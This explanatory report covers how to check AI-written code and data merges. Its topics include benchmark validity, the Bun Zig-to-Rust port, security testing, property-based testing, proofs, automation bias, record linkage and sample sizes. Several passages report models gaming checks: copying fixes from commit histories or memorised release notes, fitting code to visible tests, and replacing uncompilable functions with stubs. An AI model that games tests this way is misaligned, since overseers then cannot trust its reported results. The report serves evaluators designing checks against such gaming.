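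The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

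A rejected patch wasn't necessarily wrong, because the maintainers also rejected patches for being verbose or ignoring a project's conventions. Those faults matter little in a program that merges two files once. But some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Among patches that passed the tests, more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had faults in core functionality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

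The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because each had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human developer normally would. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. Models released since late 2025 may do better.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. By contrast, OpenAI's audit found that most tasks had faults and many had tests that rejected correct code. But OpenAI used a very different sample, made up of tasks that its model kept failing, which is where unfair tests are most likely to turn up.

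### Passing without solving the task

A model can also pass tests because the answer was in its training data. The OpenAI audit found that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

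Some models pass coding tests by looking up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of each change to the code. In a study by the coding-tool maker Cursor, reported by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

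Those figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the model could probably have solved most of the tasks it copied fixes for by itself. It had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), and its score fell by only 14 points without them.

Agents can also fit their code to the tests they see, as StrongDM's did. An evaluator can check for this by giving the agent a test that contradicts the written requirements. For the payment merge, the requirements would forbid moving a payment to another customer, while the test would expect customer 105's $30 payment to appear under customer 104. An agent can pass this test only by breaking the requirements, so one that follows them will fail the test or report the conflict.

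Withholding test scenarios from the agent makes this harder. A clerk could write several small pairs of customer and payment files, including one with a refund and one with an unknown payer, and work out the correct table for each. The firm would keep the files and tables where the agent can't read or change them, so the agent has to work from the requirements alone. The benchmarks show that the firm also has to hide anything the agent could use to reconstruct the answers, such as last year's finished tables.

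Scenarios lose value with repeated use, even if the agent learns only whether it passed. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Keeping a few scenarios for a single run at the end is therefore sensible.

### Half a million lines with an existing oracle

The strongest case for automatic checking comes from a project that already had good expected values. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 instances of Claude ran at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner has an interest in the result because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

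The new program was meant to behave like the old one. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check the program's behavior from outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. The expected values were written before the port, so the model couldn't have shaped them by misreading the code it was translating.

Sumner merged the new code in May 2026, after every test had passed on six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Two other instances of Claude also reviewed each change. They caught faults that the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) had accepted, such as code that released the same memory twice. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but not all of it.

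An early problem shows that the choice of check matters. Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, placeholders that don't do the work. After he changed the instructions, the reviewers rejected such workarounds.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did. His team had fixed all of them. He explains four:

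- Rust removed an instruction from the released version because it stood inside a debugging check. Updating a web page during development then failed in some cases, although it worked in the debugging version.
- The old program ignored a stray last byte in certain text files, whereas the new one crashed.
- A placeholder number lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded.
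- A formatting mistake added a letter to a package name, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

The first three could stop somebody's work, but the last is a silent error that more than a million comparisons hadn't caught, and that kind of error would matter in a merge.

The stable release came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced that it also passed another 1,517 tests from Node.js, the program that Bun is meant to replace. These tests are useful because another project wrote the expected values. But *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) lists at least eight regressions in version 1.4.0, including one where web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the port, and 1.4.0 contained many other changes. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports another 166 fixed issues in October, but that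 number is hard to interpret because a project of this size fixes many issues in any release.

Some evidence comes from outside the team. Prisma, a database company that runs a product on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The old version used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Piirainen is much more critical in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written shortly before the release. He cites repeated delays and more than 5,000 proposed changes still waiting for a decision. These are reasonable worries about how people will maintain the code, but they don't show that it gives wrong results.

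A firm replacing an old merging program can use the same method, running the old and new programs on last year's files and investigating each difference between the resulting tables. Agreement would be good evidence that the new program is correct, as long as last year's files include the awkward cases and the old program was right. A firm merging two files for the first time has no old program to compare against, so somebody has to supply the expected results.

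### Code that works but isn't secure

Most functional tests check what a program does with ordinary input, so they can miss security flaws that an attacker could exploit with specially chosen input. Suppose a program finds a customer by pasting the name into an SQL command. It passes the tests because they use ordinary names like "Kim". But if somebody registers a name that contains SQL instructions, the database may carry them out and reveal or delete other customers' records.

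When a program makes a secure web request, it has to check that the server's certificate matches the requested address. Bun's `fetch()` function could instead check the certificate against a name in the request's "Host" header, which some applications copy from user input. Sumner calls this an insecure default, and version 1.4.1 changed it. The old behaviour matched that of one of Node's modules, so a test that took its expected results from that module would have passed.

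For this reason, evaluators should score function and security separately and count how many programs pass both. If 80% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that both work and are secure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A firm that sees only the functional score can't tell how many of the working programs are safe to connect to its database.

### Testing with random inputs

Ordinary tests cover only cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, a person states a property that must hold for every input, and software generates hundreds or thousands of random inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the payment merge, the property could be the tracing rule, which requires each payment to stay under its own customer number or be left unmatched.

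A program might credit payments from unknown customers to somebody who hasn't paid, as in merge (d). It would pass a handwritten test in which all the payers are known. Random files will sooner or later include an unknown payer, and the program will break the rule. The testing software then removes rows as long as the failure persists, perhaps until only customer 1 and one payment from customer 2 remain. This makes the failure far easier to understand than if it were somewhere in 50,000 rows.

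Rare faults need many inputs. If a share *p* of the generated inputs triggers a fault, then:

P(*n* inputs all miss it) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a test with 100 inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, a test with 1,000 inputs 37%, and a test with 3,000 inputs 5%. But if the generator takes all its payers from the customer file, *p* is zero and no number of inputs will reveal merge (d).

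The property must also be one that the mistake would violate. A payment made on the due date should be zero days late, and swapping the two dates should turn 61 into −61, but the faulty date function satisfies both properties for every date it can read. If the same model writes the generator, it will probably put the month first there too, so the tests will never include a date with 25 in the month position, which the function can't read.

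Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, mainly to find crashes. Since the port, fuzzers have run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, about 100 billion times. According to Sumner, this led to around 15 proposed fixes. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the "oxfmtr" error, because printing the wrong name doesn't crash the program.

### What a proof leaves open

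A formal proof can cover every possible input. The Rust compiler already provides a limited version of this. It checks ordinary code without running it and rejects any that could use memory after releasing it. It doesn't check whether the code does what the programmer intended, so all 19 of Bun's regressions could compile.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe", where they take over some of the compiler's responsibility. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ code. The blog post *99.8% test coverage, 0.2% undefined behavior* notes that, the day after the merge, somebody reported that code Rust treats as safe could cause undefined behaviour, for which the language guarantees no particular result. *Bun Rust Rewrite (2026)* traces the flaw to a function that discarded the information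 the compiler uses to track how long memory stays valid. The compiler's checks worked correctly but relied on a false statement in the code.

Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and looks for undefined behaviour, found some in Bun. According to the Rust project's documentation, a clean result applies only to the runs Miri examined. Other inputs, or a different order of events, could still cause a failure.

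Programmers can prove much more than memory safety. They write a mathematical specification, and a person or a model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate checker verifies each step of the proof. This suits generated code well because the checker rejects a wrong proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

But the checker can't decide whether the specification is what the firm wanted. Suppose that the specification for the payment merge has two requirements:

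1. The assigned and unmatched amounts add up to the total of the payment file.
2. Each customer in the customer file appears exactly once in the result.

A model writes a program that credits each payment to the customer with the same number. If there is no such customer, the program credits the payment to the first customer in the file, or leaves it unmatched if the file is empty. The program counts every payment exactly once, so the total stays the same. It creates one row for each customer and never removes any, so each customer appears once. This proves that both requirements hold for every file in which no customer is listed twice.

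In the example, this program credits customer 101 with $130 instead of $100, so the table is wrong even though the proof is correct. Adding the rule that a payment must keep its customer number would exclude the program, which breaks that rule on the files with customer 1 and a payment from customer 2. The specification still wouldn't mention units, so a program that reads 1,500 cents as $1,500 could meet it.

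For the same reason, a success rate for machine-written verified code measures only how often programs met the specifications they were given. Weaker specifications are generally easier to meet, so leaving out the rule about customer numbers could raise the success rate while letting more misdirected payments through.

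## What human checking catches and where to apply it

A clerk who knows the customers might notice that customer 101 appears to have paid $130 instead of $100, even if a proof shows that the program meets its specification. The case for human review assumes that people usually notice such errors when they look. Experiments suggest that they find many, but do worse when an AI system has already suggested an answer. People also can't find errors in work they don't have time to read.

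### Teams looking for errors in published research

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by the Institute for Replication, which checks published social science. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result from the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further checks. The errors the organisers already knew about included wrongly merged datasets.

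Human-only teams couldn't use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

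Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as AI-assisted teams. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in minor errors could be. In later discussions, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but their recorded times did not differ significantly from those of the human-only teams.

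*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of expert programmers that had a similar result. Reviewers who received an LLM's comments on the code found more low-severity problems but no additional serious ones, and they didn't save time. The comments changed where the reviewers looked. This may also explain the replication trial's result, since a person working through a list of small faults has less time to check whether the data make sense.

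The trial ran from February to November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, and Brodeur and colleagues consider the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI could do. People had written the code containing the mistakes, so the trial doesn't show how well people spot a model's hallucinations. The averages also aren't detection rates, because a team that found two major errors may have missed a third.

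These errors all got past the authors and the journals. Reviewers often can't catch coding errors because they never open the code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find a fault that an AI reviewer had reported. Another used Claude Code to decide whether an AI reviewer's finding was valid, so the human check was less independent than it looks.

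### Trials with newer models

Current agents would certainly reproduce more than 37% of results. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code for 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, the new estimates had the same sign as the originals over 85% of the time, and over 70% fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. But people had already verified that these papers were reproducible, so the agents didn't have to recognise a faulty analysis, the task on which the human-only teams had the clearest advantage. The trial would have to be repeated to show whether those teams still have that advantage.

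Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two versions of a research system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the model wrote and ran the code for a complete research project, and each stage started automatically after the last. In the second, conventional software prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. Three experts judged the results and found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second.

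The failure rate fell most for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, from 88% to 16%. PubMed, a database of medical research, had two results for this dataset, compared with more than 18,000 for a British health database. This fits the idea that human judgement helps most with data that isn't discussed in the model's training text, which would include most company files.

However, the two versions differed in both the software and the human approvals. A further 80 runs suggested that each contributed. In 35% of the supervised runs, the experts found the method for establishing cause and effect unconvincing. The experiment is good evidence for the software and approvals combined, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the approvers spent checking or how often they missed a fault.

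### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A clerk who accepts a program's suggestion that customer 105 is really 104 may be making an error of commission. A clerk who reads only the flagged rows, and so misses a doubled payment elsewhere, is making an error of omission.

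In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so low confidence was a useful sign that a question needed help. But people who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 61.0% of the time when the model was wrong. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model was right, with no clear gain where it was wrong. The questions were also hard, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

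Other experiments found much less automation bias. In a study of military decisions, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of West Point cadets followed incorrect advice from an AI system. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice. The study tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how often people overlook things a machine doesn't flag.

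Studies of automation bias probably disagree partly because they used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was weak or absent when experts did something close to their real work. An accountant checking her own firm's payments may therefore be more careful than these experiments suggest, though she might not stay that careful if she had 3,000 to check.

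People may also trust AI-generated code too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers rated it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. Telling them to be more suspicious could lead them to reject good suggestions. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users with high trust in an AI system accepted more wrong advice, but those with low trust rejected more good advice.

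Changing how people review may work better than warning them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A review screen should therefore make rejecting a link as easy as approving it. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide before seeing it. For a merge, the screen could show the clerk both customer records and ask whether they belong together before revealing the program's answer.

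Reviewers also do better when they know that an error exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, had 917 programming students repair AI-generated code, some of it with deliberately planted bugs. Students were more likely to edit the code directly and to succeed on the next attempt after encountering a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own instructions to the model. But they knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them when the code failed its tests. A silent error gives no such signal, so these repair rates don't measure how many errors the students would have noticed by themselves.

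### How many errors people make

The parity argument depends on how often people make errors on the same task. For merging, the closest measurements come from Steiner and Bizer's study, in which graduate students' rules for resolving conflicts chose the wrong value a fifth of the time. The standard therefore can't be perfection, but experienced staff who know the data might do considerably better than the students.

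The replication trial offers a baseline for a simpler task, reproducing published results. Two of the 33 human-only teams failed where the organisers had succeeded with only minor changes to the code, such as correcting file paths. The published studies also show that researchers can merge data wrongly, but the organisers deliberately included studies with known errors, so the trial doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

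Experts don't always agree on what counts as a fault either. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agreement between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If a firm asks one person to judge a model's work, the result therefore depends partly on that person's standards.

A firm can test whether a model makes more errors than its own clerk by giving both the same randomly chosen rows. A third person, who isn't told whose work is whose, then checks the differences against the original documents. That person also needs to check some rows where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

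The firm can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by having two people check the same table separately:

estimated number of errors = (errors A finds × errors B finds) / errors both find

Suppose checker A finds 40 errors and checker B finds 30, 24 of which A also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50 errors. Together they found 46, so about four remain. A found 24 of B's 30 errors, which suggests that A notices about 80% of them. The calculation assumes that errors one person misses are no harder for the other to find. If some false links look right to everybody, both will miss them, and the estimate will be too low.

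### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Engineers had unlimited access to AI tools and reached the target after ten months. By then, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

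The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

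The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This makes it reasonable to suspect superficial reading, but doesn't prove it, since reviewers may have had nothing to say about those changes.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the measured rate of follow-up fixes. Supporters of built-in checks could argue that much of the lost human review was unnecessary for catching errors that break the software, and they may be right. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects nobody has acted on, and a silent error in a merged table would be one of them. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may see smaller increases in output and review load.

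*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code changes from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators" (apparently people who run many agents at once), whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

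*On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that maintainers of open-source projects closed, without an explicit review, most changes that people wrote with AI help. They approved changes faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had worked little on that code before. One might expect more scrutiny for newcomers, since they probably know less about what their changes could break.

Research teams can have the same problem. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) reports that teams using AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. Members also worked in private sessions with their own assistants, which made it harder for colleagues to understand what they had done. For example, if one person asks the model to exclude closed accounts from a merge, colleagues may not know why 400 customers are missing.

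### Sending doubtful matches to a person

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter proposed matching records by dividing pairs into links, non-links and possible links, and sending only the possible links to a person. As Dasanaike explains, their method compares two records field by field and treats each agreement as evidence of a match. Some agreements are stronger evidence than others. A shared birth year, for example, is useful evidence because two records of the same person nearly always have one, while records of different people rarely do.

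The method needs two probabilities for each field. Let *m* be the chance that the field agrees when two records refer to the same person, and *u* the chance that it agrees when they don't. The score is then:

- log₂(*m* / *u*) if the field agrees
- log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)) if it differs

The scores for all fields are added together, and each additional point doubles the odds that the pair is a match. With invented but plausible probabilities, three fields might score as follows:

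| Field | *m* | *u* | Score if it agrees | Score if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.98 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.005 | +7.3 | −2.3 |

Scores range from −12.2 for a pair of records that agrees on nothing to 19.5 for a pair that agrees on everything. A woman who has changed her surname scores 8.6 when the program compares her old and new records, and a father and son at the same address score 8.3. Only the woman's records are a match, but no sensible cutoff would reliably separate the two cases. A person can tell them apart by looking up a first name or a marriage record.

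Fellegi and Sunter's rule therefore uses two thresholds. The firm decides how many false links and missed links it can tolerate, and the rule sets the thresholds so that as few pairs as possible fall between them. The simple version assumes that fields agree or differ independently within each group of pairs. This assumption fails for family members who share a surname and a postcode, so adding the scores for those two fields exaggerates the evidence.

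Suppose that a file produces these pairs:

| Score | Pairs | True matches |
|---|---|---|
| Above 12 | 8,000 | 7,990 |
| 8 to 12 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| 0 to 8 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Below 0 | 200,000 | 20 |

With a single cutoff at 8 and no review, the program makes 310 false links and misses 320 true ones. The next table shows what happens if a clerk reviews some of the pairs, taking 30 seconds for each:

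| Scores the clerk reviews | Time | False and missed links, clerk always right | False and missed links, clerk right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 310 and 320 | 310 and 320 |
| 8 to 12 | 12.5 hours | 10 and 320 | 40 and 440 |
| 0 to 12 | 25 hours | 10 and 20 | 160 and 170 |

The program already gets 80% of these 3,000 pairs right by applying the cutoff, which leaves 600 errors. A perfect clerk would remove all 600 in 25 hours, but one who is right 90% of the time would reduce the total by only 300, and one who is right 80% of the time wouldn't reduce it at all. Human review is worthwhile only if the person is more accurate than the program *on the doubtful pairs*, which usually requires information the program doesn't have.

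The firm should also consider which errors cost more. Reviewing only the scores from 8 to 12 removes most false links. If the clerk then reviews the lower scores, missed links fall sharply, but the clerk's own mistakes raise false links from 40 to 160. A firm that mainly wants to avoid crediting payments to the wrong customer could stop after the first 12.5 hours.

Neither option finds the ten false links that score above 12, because the program accepts them without review. The clerk can estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the accepted links.

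### What a random sample can show

Random samples of rows follow the same formula as random test inputs. If a share *p* of the rows in a large table is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen rows contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 299 rows would be clean only 4.95% of the time. If someone checks 299 rows and finds no error, the firm can therefore have 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The required sample grows quickly as the firm becomes more demanding:

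| Error rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Rows to check, all without an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of a table hardly affects how well a sample estimates its error rate, unless the sample is a large part of the table. A sample of 299 rows with no errors supports the same claim about the error rate in a table of 10,000 rows as in one of ten million. But an error rate just below 1% still means almost 100 wrong rows in the first table and almost 100,000 in the second.

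A sample is also very likely to miss a rare error. If one row in a 10,000-row file is corrupt, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one corrupt row rises to about 26% if there are ten, 78% if there are 50 and 95% if there are 100. Sampling can show that a mailing list is accurate enough to use, but it can't rule out a single serious error, such as a $1 million payment to the wrong account.

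These calculations assume that the checker notices every wrong row in the sample. A checker who notices 80% of wrong rows needs 373 clean rows to support the 1% claim, and one who notices half needs 598. Someone who compares each row with the original invoice will probably notice more errors than someone who only asks whether the row looks plausible. Merge (d), which assigned customer 105's payment to customer 104, would pass a plausibility check.

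If the sample contains an error, correcting that row isn't enough to declare the table clean. A firm willing to accept one error must decide that in advance and check 473 rows to support the 1% claim. The firm should also find out what caused the error. A program that misread one date from the British branch has probably misread others, so checking every date from that branch is more useful than drawing another random sample.

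The source of the sample also affects which errors a checker can find. Merge (b) dropped customer 104, so no sample of its finished rows can include that customer. To find missing records, the checker has to draw rows from each source file and look for them in the finished table. False links are easier to find by starting with the finished table and tracing its entries back to the source files.

Automated reviewers also have trouble detecting missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had made the seven remaining errors by deleting information. The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so a person using such a system would still have to check its findings.

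### Checking rows, code or requirements

Sampling is a poor choice for items where a single mistake could do serious harm and be hard to undo. Someone should check every one of these items against evidence from outside the merge. Usually only part of a table is this important. Suppose a firm has 10,000 payments, of which 200 are above $10,000. A clerk could check all 200 and a random sample of 299 from the rest. At two minutes per row to find the invoice, those 499 rows would take about 17 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole table.

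For the most serious items, the firm may want a second checker. That person should not see the first checker's verdict, because they might defer to it, much as people with automation bias defer to a machine's output.

When a program merged the files, checking the code before the rows is often quicker. The line that joins the two files could show that the program keeps only matching customers, which affects every row in the table. This works less well when a model wrote the table directly, because there is no code that applies to every row and the model may have made a different mistake in each one.

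Code that looks correct can still be wrong for the data. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) studied 22 people checking answers from an early AI data assistant. In one task, the assistant was asked to list the top five Nivea products but missed those listed under "Nivea Men". A reviewer who read only the code might have found nothing wrong with a search for "Nivea". Listing the brand names in the file would have revealed the problem. Reviewers of merging code should likewise look at the different units, date formats and customer types that occur in the data.

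In another task, a person wanted to know how many items customers had returned. The assistant counted the total quantity, but the person meant the number of different products. Neither the code nor the data could show which count was intended, so someone had to clarify the request, ideally before the assistant wrote any code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on this kind of error. In one experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. Other experiments used code that broke conventions of a particular field, for example by calculating part-year insurance premiums with a fixed 365-day year. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The experiments were very small, but people who don't know the convention would probably struggle to find these errors too.

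This is a good reason to have the person who knows the business review the requirements first. For the payment merge, she needs to say whether amounts are in dollars or cents, whether customers without payments should stay in the table, and what should happen to a payment from an unknown customer. These decisions take a few minutes and apply to every row. She can then leave the row counts and totals to software and spend her time on the cases that require her knowledge of the business, starting with the $30 from customer 105.
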